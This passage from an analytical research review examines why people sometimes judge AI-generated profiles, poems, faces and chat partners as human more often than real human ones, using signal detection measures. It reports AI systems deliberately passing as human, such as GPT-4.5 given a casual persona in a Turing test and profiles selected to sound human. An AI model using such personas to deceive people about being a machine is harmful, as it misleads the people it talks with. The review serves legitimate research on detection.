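Judges may score near 50% because they have no useful cues or because their good and bad cues cancel out. Suppose a reader judges 100 AI profiles and 100 human ones. Thirty of the AI profiles and ten of the human ones are repetitive, ten of the AI profiles and thirty of the human ones contain spelling mistakes, and no profile has both faults. If she calls every faulty profile AI and guesses at random on the rest, she will label about 70 profiles of each kind as AI. Her accuracy will be about 50% and her d′ about zero, even though she is right on 75% of the repetitive profiles and only 25% of the misspelt ones.

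If a newer model stops repeating itself, the reader will label only about 55 of its profiles as AI, but still 70 of the human ones, and her accuracy will fall to 42.5%. Her habits haven't changed, but she has lost the good cue that was making up for the bad one. A reader who scores at chance with an old model can therefore score below chance with a new one.

For the real profiles, a rough estimate from the published odds ratios is that the three valid cues raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points and the four reversed cues lowered it by about 0.5. This estimate assumes that all 15 features are measured in standard deviations and are unrelated to one another. Multiplying the logarithms of a feature's two odds ratios gives its approximate contribution to the gap in log-odds between AI and human profiles. Dividing that by 4 gives the approximate gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm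 rate, and half of that gap is the effect on accuracy.

From the same figures, the matching index (G) is just above zero, compared with roughly −.5 for viewers of White AI faces. However, bad cues can't be the main reason for the low scores, because most of what moved readers' answers had nothing to do with the 15 features. If readers had weighted every feature perfectly but still relied on the features as weakly as they did, they would have scored only about 52%.

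Jakesch and colleagues attribute more of the judges' errors to misleading cues. They tested a rule that calls a profile AI if at least one in three crowdworkers marked it as nonsensical or repetitive, and point out that it would have been right 58.8% of the time. This shows that the AI profiles had flaws people could see. But 58.8% is an optimistic target for a single reader, because the rule pools the opinions of two or three people and applies them consistently.

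### Profiles chosen to sound human

The team then tried to produce a reversal deliberately. They trained classifiers on the answers from the main experiments, and these classifiers correctly predicted a reader's verdict on a new profile about 58% of the time. The team generated many new profiles, kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human, and drew 100 of these for each site. About 200 new participants per site judged them along with 100 ordinary AI profiles and 100 real ones.

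Participants judged 65.7% of the optimised profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the real ones and 51.6% of the ordinary AI ones. For freelancers, 71% of the optimised profiles were judged human. Overall, participants correctly identified 34.3% of the optimised profiles as AI (the hit rate) and mistook 48.3% of the real ones for AI (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of −0.36. The same calculation gives −0.38 for Miller and colleagues' face experiment.

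This is stronger evidence than the table of cues, because the team chose the profiles before anyone had judged them and had preregistered two of the three experiments. It still doesn't show which cue swayed the judges, since the chosen profiles could have differed from the others in many ways at once. The team produced the reversal by selecting texts, without using a better language model, and researchers can make the same kind of selection by accident when they pick their samples.

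### Poems that readers preferred to Shakespeare

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, found that readers did worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones, even though the AI poems were not selected for quality. The researchers collected five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, leaving out each poet's ten most popular works. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced. Each of 1,634 participants learned the name of one poet, read that poet's five poems and the five imitations in random order, and said which were written by a human and which by AI.

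Readers were right 46.6% of the time about whether a poem was written by a human or by AI. Since half the poems were AI-generated, readers must have called AI poems human about seven percentage points more often than they did human-written ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17. Over 16,340 answers, that gap is far too large to come from random guessing.

Readers judged only 100 poems, however, so a few unusual ones could have distorted the average. Porter and Machery therefore used a mixed model, a regression that gives each poem its own baseline and treats the 100 poems as a sample from a larger set. The odds that readers would call a human poem human were 0.76 times the odds for an AI poem, and this difference was still highly significant. The five poems that readers least often called human were all by human poets, while four of the five they most often called human were by ChatGPT.

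The effect is real but small. These readers averaged 4.66 correct answers out of ten poems, compared with the five expected from guessing. Authorship and the poet's identity together explained about 1% of the variation in their answers. Readers agreed with one another even less than the profile readers had, with a kappa of 0.005.

Rhyme may explain part of the reversal. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems but only 40% of the human ones, so steady rhyme was a good sign that ChatGPT had written a poem. Readers seem to have taken it as a sign of a human author, perhaps because they thought AI would be bad at rhyming. Adding rhyme, length and a few other formal features to the statistical model moved the odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.83. If the estimate for rhyme is right, rhyme accounts for two or three of the seven percentage points. But the estimate fell short of the strict significance threshold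 the researchers had set in advance, so rhyme is only a likely explanation.

### From liking a poem to thinking it human

Porter and Machery base their main explanation on how much people enjoyed the poems. In a second experiment, 696 new participants rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and meaning. The AI poems scored higher on 13 qualities, with the largest gap in rhythm, and about the same on originality. All five AI poems scored higher in overall quality than any of the five human poems.

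A third of the participants, 230 people, were not told who or what wrote the poems, and judged each poem's origin after rating it. The others were told that the poems were by a human or by AI, which also affected their ratings. The 230 called 61% of the AI poems human, but only 55% of the human poems. In a model without the ratings, the odds of a "human" answer were 35% lower for human poems than for AI poems. When Porter and Machery added four scores that summarised the ratings, human poems no longer had lower odds. The best predictor of a "human" answer was how well a poem conveyed an image, a theme or a mood.

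Porter and Machery propose that readers expect AI poems to be worse than human ones. People who seldom read poetry find the AI poems easier to understand and enjoy them more, so they conclude that a person wrote them. They may also mistake the difficulty of a human poem for a machine's failure to make sense. In the first experiment, participants explaining their answers used variations of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones.

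Readers in both studies took nonsense as a sign of AI. This was one of the profile readers' best cues, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 did sometimes write nonsense. But it misled the poetry readers, because ChatGPT's poems were simple and clear, while T. S. Eliot's were not.

The argument's weak point is the direction of cause, because a reader who suspects by the second line that a machine wrote the poem may enjoy the rest less. Participants rated the poems before giving their verdicts on authorship, but they knew that the study concerned authorship and could have made up their minds before rating anything. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reanalysed the data, gives two further possibilities. Some other impression, such as a sense that the writer meant something, might raise both liking and belief in a human author. People may also want their two answers to be consistent.

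For the same participant and the same poem, each extra point of quality on the seven-point scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" answer. AI poems scored 5.30 on average and human poems 4.18. If the relationship is causal, that difference would make readers call AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often, more than enough to produce the six-point gap. In that case, these readers would have done slightly better than chance if both sets of poems had received equally high ratings.

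Readers' belief that a human wrote a poem can't explain why they preferred the AI poems. Chen and colleagues found that participants rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they believed a human had written it. But they believed this only six percentage points more often about AI poems than about human poems, so the belief could have raised the AI poems' average by only about 0.05 points. It is less certain whether the preference led readers to answer "human". To test that, an experiment would have to change how much people enjoy a poem without changing its words.

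A much larger test with pictures shows that liking doesn't always push accuracy below chance. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online quiz in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then chose a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their own favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to others and how often they answered "human" in general. The effect was almost the same for AI and human favourites, and positive for all 50 pictures. Participants were still right 60.6% of the time, calling 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI ones human.

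The two experiments differed in how much people liked the AI works. AI pictures made up 55.6% of people's favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures they judged, so liking a picture was almost useless as a clue to its origin. In the poetry experiment, people strongly preferred the AI works. In both cases, people were more inclined to judge a work human if they liked it, but this systematically misleads them only when they prefer the AI works.

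### Davis's objections

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, objects to the word "indistinguishable". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and found that ChatGPT wrote almost everything in regular metre and four-line stanzas, with simple rhymes and no interesting metaphors. His rule calls a poem AI if it is a single couplet, a Shakespearean sonnet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It gets 43 of 49 AI poems and 44 of 50 human ones right, for a d′ of about 2.3. Five of its six mistakes on human poems are real Shakespeare sonnets. (He left out one AI poem because ChatGPT had simply copied the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*.)

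Davis devised the rule after seeing the answers, so it would probably score below 88% on other AI poems. It did work on other human poems, correctly classifying about 85% of the 702 in an anthology as human. He is right that the two sets of poems were easy to tell apart in principle. But the experiment tested ordinary readers, and his rule makes their result more puzzling. If the poems had been alike, readers would have scored 50%. They scored less because the poems differed in obvious ways, and at least one of those differences, rhyme, probably misled them.

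Davis accepts that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier, but he denies that this makes the poems good. About 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, and someone reading quickly may reasonably choose a cheerful, shallow poem. The preference is evidence about first impressions rather than literary merit.

Readers with different training judge AI writing differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of human and AI excerpts. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers usually chose the human excerpt as better written (the odds of choosing the AI one were 0.13). The other readers more often chose the AI excerpt (odds of 1.82), although they hardly agreed with one another.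 *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which compared five public datasets, also attributes conflicting verdicts on AI stories partly to differences between readers.

He also objects to the choice of poets. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and he suspects that readers would have liked Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more. If so, the reversal should shrink when the human poems are as easy to enjoy as the AI ones. A later Czech experiment happens to offer a partial test of this.

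### Results with newer models

In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write another stanza. Their 126 participants, mostly students, each judged 16 stanzas, some by GPT-4.5 and some by the original poets, and never saw both versions of the same stanza. Half of the source material was modern verse from a poetry magazine, mostly unrhymed, and the rest was nonsense verse, a playful genre that often rhymes.

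Participants were right 45.8% of the time. The researchers describe this as chance level, but their 95% confidence interval of 43.3% to 48.3% excludes 50%. The below-chance result came from the modern poems, where accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 51.4% for nonsense verse.

Davis's objection would predict this pattern. Readers thought the AI stanzas made much more sense than the human ones in modern poetry (2.49 against 1.61 on a five-point scale) but only slightly more in nonsense verse (1.80 against 1.71). GPT-4.5 also added rhymes to modern poems that mostly had none, whereas AI and human nonsense verse rhymed equally well. AI and human writing therefore differed most in ease of reading in modern poetry, where people did worst. The genres differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show that clarity caused the errors.

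The experiment also replicated the link between liking a text and believing that a human wrote it. Participants preferred the AI stanzas (2.0 against 1.4 for the human ones). They gave an average of 2.3 to stanzas they believed were human and 1.0 to those they believed were AI. The more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to identify its author correctly. Marklová and colleagues point out that their data don't show whether liking or belief came first. Their analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between stanzas, and with only 32 stanzas, a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

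Two smaller poetry studies had different results. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people familiar with English poetry labelled 46 of 80 human poems (57.5%) as AI, but only 110 of 240 AI poems (46%). That gives a d′ of −0.29, with a standard error of at least 0.16, so the reversal is only suggestive. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) found no reversal. Fifty humanities students and graduates labelled 54% of poems by established poets as human, and 52% of poems by a language model writing as "Naomi Efron". The researchers had left out some near-duplicates among the AI poems, which should not have made the rest easier to detect.

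Studies of fiction have again found a preference for AI writing, but have not provided evidence that readers identify it worse than chance. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 1,682 adults short stories by people and by ChatGPT. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that people were not very good at telling the two apart, which could mean they did slightly better than chance, no better than chance, or worse. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), Farrell found a slight preference for two stories by ChatGPT-4o over one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but the study had only 20 readers.

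For everyday prose, newer work supports the idea that readers rely on poor cues, though not every detail of the 2023 table. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that people took emotion in health advice as a sign of a human writer, and that AI-written diabetes advice containing such cues misled them. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, readers correctly identified 58.6% of the fake AI texts but only 44.6% of the truthful ones, perhaps because people associate AI with content that seems wrong. These are hit rates, so the lower figure doesn't establish a reversal.

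Long words, one of the old reversed cues, also misled the language models that Laubrock tested. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the mistake appeared after post-training, when the correlation between word length and "AI" answers rose from −.04 to +.24. Some human readers have apparently learned better cues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who wrote with language models every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy.

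## The view that a habit of answering "human" explains the low scores

People may assume that a real person made whatever they see unless something looks wrong. They would then miss most good fakes, even though no feature of the fakes had misled them, and many "below chance" scores would reflect only a high threshold for answering "AI". This explanation is simpler than those based on cues and on liking, which both assume that people examine an item and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

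A high threshold can even be the best policy. To get as many answers right as possible, a judge with a positive d′ who expects a share p of the items to be AI should set her criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′.

Suppose a judge separates AI from human items very well, with a d′ of 2, and expects one item in ten to be AI. The criterion c that maximises her expected accuracy is ln(9)/2, or about 1.10, which gives a hit rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If her expectation is correct, she will be right 93% of the time, but a researcher who looked only at her hit rate would call her worse than chance. Less able judges have even more reason to answer "human", because weak evidence should seldom outweigh a strong expectation that an item is real. This habit works well where AI items are rare but lowers accuracy in an experiment where half the items are AI.

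### Truth bias in lie detection

Research on lying offers a precedent. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, but they correctly classified only 47% of lies, compared with 61% of truths. With lies as the signal, the hit rate is .47 and the false-alarm rate is .39, which gives a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0.18. The judges were therefore slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, even though they caught fewer than half of the lies.

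Psychologists call this leaning truth bias. The communication researcher Timothy Levine made it part of truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what others tell them. *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* explains that Levine distinguishes truth bias, in which someone considers whether a statement is true and leans towards believing it, from the truth default, in which they accept it passively. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) applied the theory to Bond and DePaulo's data and considered the effects of researchers usually using equal numbers of lies and truths.

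Participants in a detection study judge whether each item is real, so the study can measure only active judgments. Passive acceptance occurs when nobody has asked them to judge. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) used videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Viewers who saw a deepfake without any warning were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary than viewers who saw only genuine videos. The researchers told another group that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Among those who then picked a single video, 39.3% picked the right one, which is below 50% but above the 20% expected from random guessing.

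People who lean towards answering "true" or "human" can still use cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) used the lens model to test two explanations for poor lie detection, that people rely on invalid cues and that valid cues are scarce. People did use cues, strongly associating lying with an impression of incompetence (r = .59). A judge can therefore lean towards "human" and also mistake signs of AI for signs of a human, and vice versa.

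### What the averages show

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They defined deepfakes as any AI-generated media designed to look real, including text.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of estimates | Accuracy derived from odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 | 45% |
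| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 | 35% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 | 40% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 | 40% |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 | 39% |

All five intervals include 50%, but they are too wide to establish the team's conclusion that people perform at chance level. Average accuracy for text, for example, could be anywhere from 37%, which is well below chance, to 66%, which would indicate a moderate ability to detect AI-generated text.

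Although the last column seems to show that people do much worse than chance, an odds ratio below 1 is possible even when they do better than chance. The preprint *As good as chance* states that an odds ratio of 0.64 means participants have a 39% chance of detecting deepfakes. That figure comes from 0.64/(1 + 0.64), the usual way of turning odds into a probability. But an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so the conversion works only if the second set is even. If the ratio compares right answers on fakes with right answers on real items, a value below 1 shows only that people recognise real items more often than fakes. People who correctly identified 55.5% of fakes and 66% of real items would have an odds ratio of 0.64 and a d′ of +0.55.

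Second-hand figures support this reading. According to a blog post by the company Ceartas, the meta-analysis found accuracies of 62% for fake audio and 70% for real audio, 53% and 68% for images, and 52% and 66% for text. The figures for fakes match the pooled accuracies in the table, which suggests that the pooled accuracies are hit rates. The image figures also give an odds ratio of 0.53, which converts to the 35% in the last column. If Ceartas copied the numbers correctly, people had a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.2 for images and text.

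Diel and colleagues also pooled d′ directly and found no significant difference from zero. However, of the 137 results they analysed, 67 were accuracies and 62 were odds ratios, which leaves only eight values of d′.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a later meta-analysis of still pictures of faces, is easier to interpret. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, significantly above chance, and people were more accurate on real faces than on fakes. With equal numbers of each, that means a positive d′ and a positive c. On average, people had some ability to tell the faces apart and leaned towards "real", as they do towards "true" when judging lies.

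That average could include reversals in particular experiments, because a larger number of experiments with a positive d′ would hide a few with a d′ of −0.5. Stockner and colleagues found large differences between studies, which were related to the year of publication, the quality of the study, the type of deepfake and the way participants gave their answers.

### Low hit rates that need no reversal

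A bias towards answering "human" can look like an inability to tell AI from people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants texted with one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which is close to an even split and is the basis for the title. But they judged real people to be human 67% of the time. They therefore identified GPT-4 as AI 46% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook people for AI 33% of the time (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of 0.34 and a c of 0.27, which means participants could distinguish GPT-4 from people to some extent but leaned towards answering "human".

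People in group chats also tend to answer "human". In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants correctly labelled 65.8% of the humans in their conversations, but only half of those they labelled human were human. They therefore used the label about 1.3 times (.658 / .500) as often as they would have if every label had been correct.

People judging pictures sometimes favour one answer but show no measurable ability to tell real from fake. *Is this real?*, a 2026 comparison of people and machines, found that people judging deepfake faces performed at chance, leaned towards "real" and had little confidence in detecting the fakes. The researchers' university, the University of Florida (2026), reports that computer programs were up to 97% accurate on the pictures, so the pictures contained evidence that people failed to use.

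A bias toward answering "human" could also explain the hit rates of 28% to 33% among the language instructors, the viewers of FLUX images and the Milan students. People who couldn't tell the items apart at all would produce those rates if their bias, measured as c, were between 0.44 and 0.58. That is somewhat more than the 0.3 to 0.4 measured in several experiments.

The view fits Miller and colleagues' face experiment less well. Their viewers judged 49% of the photographs to be AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of assuming faces are real.

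### Testing faces singly and in pairs

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, by Gray and colleagues, comes closest to settling this question for faces. The team measured people's tendency to answer "human" in one experiment, and in another used a test that this tendency cannot affect.

The study used 80 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Each set contained 60 White and 20 non-White faces, half of them male, with no hats, glasses or hands covering the face. In the first experiment, participants saw one face at a time for up to ten seconds and answered "real" or "not real". The participants were 63 super-recognisers, 62 volunteers from the same research database with ordinary scores on face-recognition tests, and 61 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

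In the second experiment, 69 super-recognisers, 54 database volunteers and 65 people from Prolific saw an AI face and a photograph side by side and said which was not real. The two faces appeared to have the same gender and ethnicity. Gray and colleagues call both experiments forced choice, but only this one meets this report's definition.

The team also gave new groups of super-recognisers and Prolific participants about five minutes of training before each test. The table shows all the results.

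| Group | AI faces caught (single faces) | d′ (single faces) | c (single faces) | Correct (pairs) | d′ (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Database volunteers, untrained | 30% | −0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | −0.31 |
| Prolific, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% | 0.58 |
| Prolific, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% | −0.09 |

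Without training, both ordinary groups had a d′ significantly below zero and a c significantly above it when they judged single faces. They called AI faces "real" more often than they did real faces, and they also leaned towards answering "real" overall. The formulas give a hit rate of 28% for a judge with the Prolific group's average d′ and c. She would catch 37% of the AI faces if she had the same leaning but a d′ of zero, and 40% if she had the same d′ but no leaning. The negative d′ and the leaning therefore contributed about equally to the low hit rate.

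Untrained super-recognisers were biased towards answering "real" about as much as everyone else, but their d′ was almost exactly zero, so this bias fully explains why they caught only 41% of the AI faces.

The paired test shows that a habit of answering "human" does not fully explain the low scores. Ordinary participants were right only 42% of the time, significantly below chance in both groups. Super-recognisers scored 54%, not significantly different from chance.

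The reversal was smaller when people judged pairs, with a d′ of about −0.31 against −0.48 for single faces. A d′ of −0.48 would give a score of about 37% in pairs. Seeing a photograph next to the AI face may have helped people a little. Impressions of AI faces may also vary less than impressions of photographs, which could have exaggerated the single-face result. But different people took the two tests, and the difference in d′ is only about twice its standard error, so chance may have contributed.

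Haste is not a good explanation either. The database volunteers spent an average of 2.3 seconds judging each single face, about as long as the super-recognisers, but did as badly as the Prolific group, which averaged 1.6 seconds.

### What five minutes of training changed

In the training, participants saw six AI faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten practice faces, learning after each whether they had been right, and looked at the flawed examples again.

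Training almost eliminated the leaning in both groups. It also brought ordinary participants' d′ close to zero, so they no longer did worse than chance but still couldn't tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Super-recognisers became clearly better than chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount, so Gray and colleagues doubt that super-recognisers had been relying on visible flaws before training. If they had, training about flaws should have helped them less than it helped ordinary participants.

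The hit rates alone exaggerate the benefit. Among ordinary participants, they rose from 31% to 51%. For a judge with average values, removing the leaning towards "real" would raise the hit rate from 28% to 40%, and the improvement in d′ would then raise it to 49%. More than half of the gain therefore came from a greater willingness to answer "not real". The paired test excludes that effect, and on it ordinary participants improved by only six percentage points, from 42% to 48%, while super-recognisers improved by ten.

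Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained participants separately instead of dividing one group at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower on some of the screening tests, which makes it less likely that they were simply better with faces. The researchers did not test anyone again later, so the improvement may have been temporary.

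### Choosing between a person and a chatbot

The test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 is also a forced choice. An interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then says which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2026) note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that interrogators who talk to one partner at a time can go wrong by judging everyone to be human. Interrogators who talk to two partners know that exactly one of them is human.

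The pair ran the test with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes. Some models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others had only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, with background information such as recent news. The test also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise an obvious machine.

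| AI system | Chosen as human (students) | Chosen as human (Prolific) | Chosen as human (all) | Interrogators' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

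*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported as a preprint that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of games (185 of 254, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 78%), and the published version keeps that figure. Each interrogator met the persona version at most once, so a few gullible people could not have produced the result. Being right 27% of the time corresponds to a d′ of √2·z(.27), or −0.87, a larger reversal than in any of the face experiments.

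With basic instructions, the same model produced no reversal, and interrogators identified the human 64% of the time overall. The students did clearly better than chance, while the Prolific group's results did not differ significantly from chance. Llama 3.1 with the persona produced a reversal in the Prolific group but not among the students. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students had more in common with their human partners, such as knowledge of the campus, and could draw on this in their questions.

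The persona may have worked by supplying cues that people associate with humans. Interrogators most often cited linguistic style, such as typing errors, as the reason for their judgments. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they tended to choose partners who made small typos, seemed not to know something or answered directly without sounding formal. A model told to write like a casual young person may show some of these signs more consistently than a real stranger. Jones and Bergen did not measure which features separated the humans from the models, so this explanation is a guess. They also chose the persona and the two models that used it after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result applies to chatbots prepared to do well on the test.

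More time seems to have helped interrogators somewhat, although the models also changed. Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 people from Prolific, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Dolan reports that interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. The 59% for GPT-5 corresponds to a d′ of −0.32. If the 396 games were split evenly between the three systems, the standard error of that percentage would be about four percentage points, so the evidence that interrogators did worse than chance is much weaker than with GPT-4.5.

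### Forced choices that people get right

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond pass or fail* that people did better than chance in a paired test of written answers. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation, such as a deception or a misunderstanding, and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The team used only correct answers, so that mistakes about the story could not reveal who or what wrote them. Some participants had to pick the AI answer and others the human one.

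Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ as z(H) − z(F), without the correction for paired tests. Dividing their values by √2 makes them comparable with the others in this section.

| AI answers by | d′ when looking for the AI answer | d′ when looking for the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

All four values are significantly above zero. Nobody had told the models to imitate people, so the closest comparison is with GPT-4.5 given basic instructions, for which interrogators had a d′ of 0.51. The two sets of results are compatible if people can usually recognise a model's ordinary writing but not its well-chosen imitation of a person writing casually.

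Participants' accuracy fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5 partly because they relied on an outdated cue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and participants correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but participants still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish AI answers from human ones. Length no longer helped them, but no cue misled them enough to push their accuracy below chance.

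Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. It was better than chance when asked to identify the AI answer, with a corrected d′ of 0.56, but far worse than chance when asked to identify the human one, at −0.78. In both cases it tended to pick the longer answer, which was usually the AI's. A forced-choice test rules out a general leaning towards "human", but a judge who picks the more prominent item whatever the question will still appear skilled on one version of the test and worse than chance on the other.

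Jones and Bergen asked only who was human, so some interrogators may have picked the livelier partner. Human participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did much better than GPT-4 when looking for the human answer, which makes such a habit less likely to explain a score as low as 27%. The face results are more secure, because ordinary participants had a negative d′ with both single faces and pairs.

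People have also scored above chance in other Turing-style tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, listeners judged real English speakers to be human 86.7% of the time and the most convincing machine 37.8% of the time, for a d′ of 1.42. In *A moral Turing test*, people judged whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice, and their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

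### Which results are bias and which are reversal

A habit of answering "human" cannot by itself make d′ negative or change a forced-choice score, so these measures are enough to classify most of the results so far.

| Result | d′ | c | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, Bond and DePaulo | 0.20 | 0.18 | Leaning |
| GPT-4 with one partner at a time, Jones and Bergen | 0.34 | 0.27 | Leaning |
| Single StyleGAN3 faces, untrained super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.32 | Leaning |
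| Single StyleGAN3 faces, untrained ordinary viewers | −0.48 | 0.36 | Both |
| White StyleGAN2 faces, Miller and colleagues | −0.38 | 0.22 | Both |
| Optimised profiles, Jakesch and colleagues | −0.36 | 0.22 | Both |
| Poems, Porter and Machery | −0.17 | unknown | Reversal, possibly with a leaning |
| Pairs with StyleGAN3 faces, untrained ordinary viewers | −0.31 | does not apply | Reversal |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, Jones and Bergen | −0.87 | does not apply | Reversal |
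| Hit rates of 28% to 33% without false-alarm rates | unknown | unknown | Undecided |

The habit of answering "human" is therefore common and explains some of the results reported as worse than chance. It cannot explain the results for the paired faces or for GPT-4.5 with a persona. In the three cases marked "both", removing the habit would raise the hit rate to 40–43%, still below the 50% expected from unbiased guessing.

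## The view that the choice of samples produces the reversal

A paired test removes any general bias towards answering "human", but its result still depends on which items the researchers put in the pairs. If they pick the AI faces that look most like real people, viewers may choose the wrong face more than half the time. The negative d′ would be real for those faces, but it wouldn't show that AI faces in general look more human than photographs.

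This explanation is compatible with reversed cues. A judge may call an AI-generated poem human because it rhymes, and the set may contain many such poems because someone picked them. The reversal should disappear in a fresh, unselected set of items if selection caused it, but should persist if reversed cues did.

### Keeping the most human-looking of several items

Suppose AI and human items look equally human on average, so d′ is zero. For each AI item the experiment needs, a researcher generates n items and keeps the one that looks most human to her.

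When n is 2, her impression of the item she keeps lies above the midpoint of the pair by half the gap between them. The gap between two random draws from a bell curve averages 2/√π standard deviations, so her impression of the kept item is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. This expected advantage, m, rises to 1.16 for n = 5 and 1.54 for n = 10.

Later judges will only partly share her impressions. If theirs correlate with hers at ρ, items that seem m standard deviations above average to her will seem, on average, only ρ·m above average to them. The human items stay where they were, so

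d′ = −ρ·m.

With n = 5 and ρ = .5, d′ is about −0.58. A judge who favours neither answer is then right with probability Φ(d′/2), or about 39%, where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x.

| AI items generated for each one kept | m | d′ if ρ = .3 | Accuracy | d′ if ρ = .5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.17 | 47% | −0.28 | 44% |
| 5 | 1.16 | −0.35 | 43% | −0.58 | 39% |
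| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | 41% | −0.77 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.75 | 35% | −1.25 | 27% |

Modest selection can therefore produce reversals as large as those in the face experiments. If judges distinguish unselected items with sensitivity d₀, selection changes that sensitivity to d₀ − ρ·m and causes a reversal only when ρ·m is larger than d₀.

The calculation treats the kept items as a bell curve of the original width, although they vary slightly less. With n = 5 and ρ = .5, their standard deviation is about 0.93 instead of 1, which changes the accuracy by less than a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the n candidates are independent. If they are near-copies from the same prompt, the researcher has less to choose from and the shift will be smaller. Finally, ρ describes one selector and one later judge. If several people choose together, their shared impression will usually predict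 other people's impressions better than one person's would.

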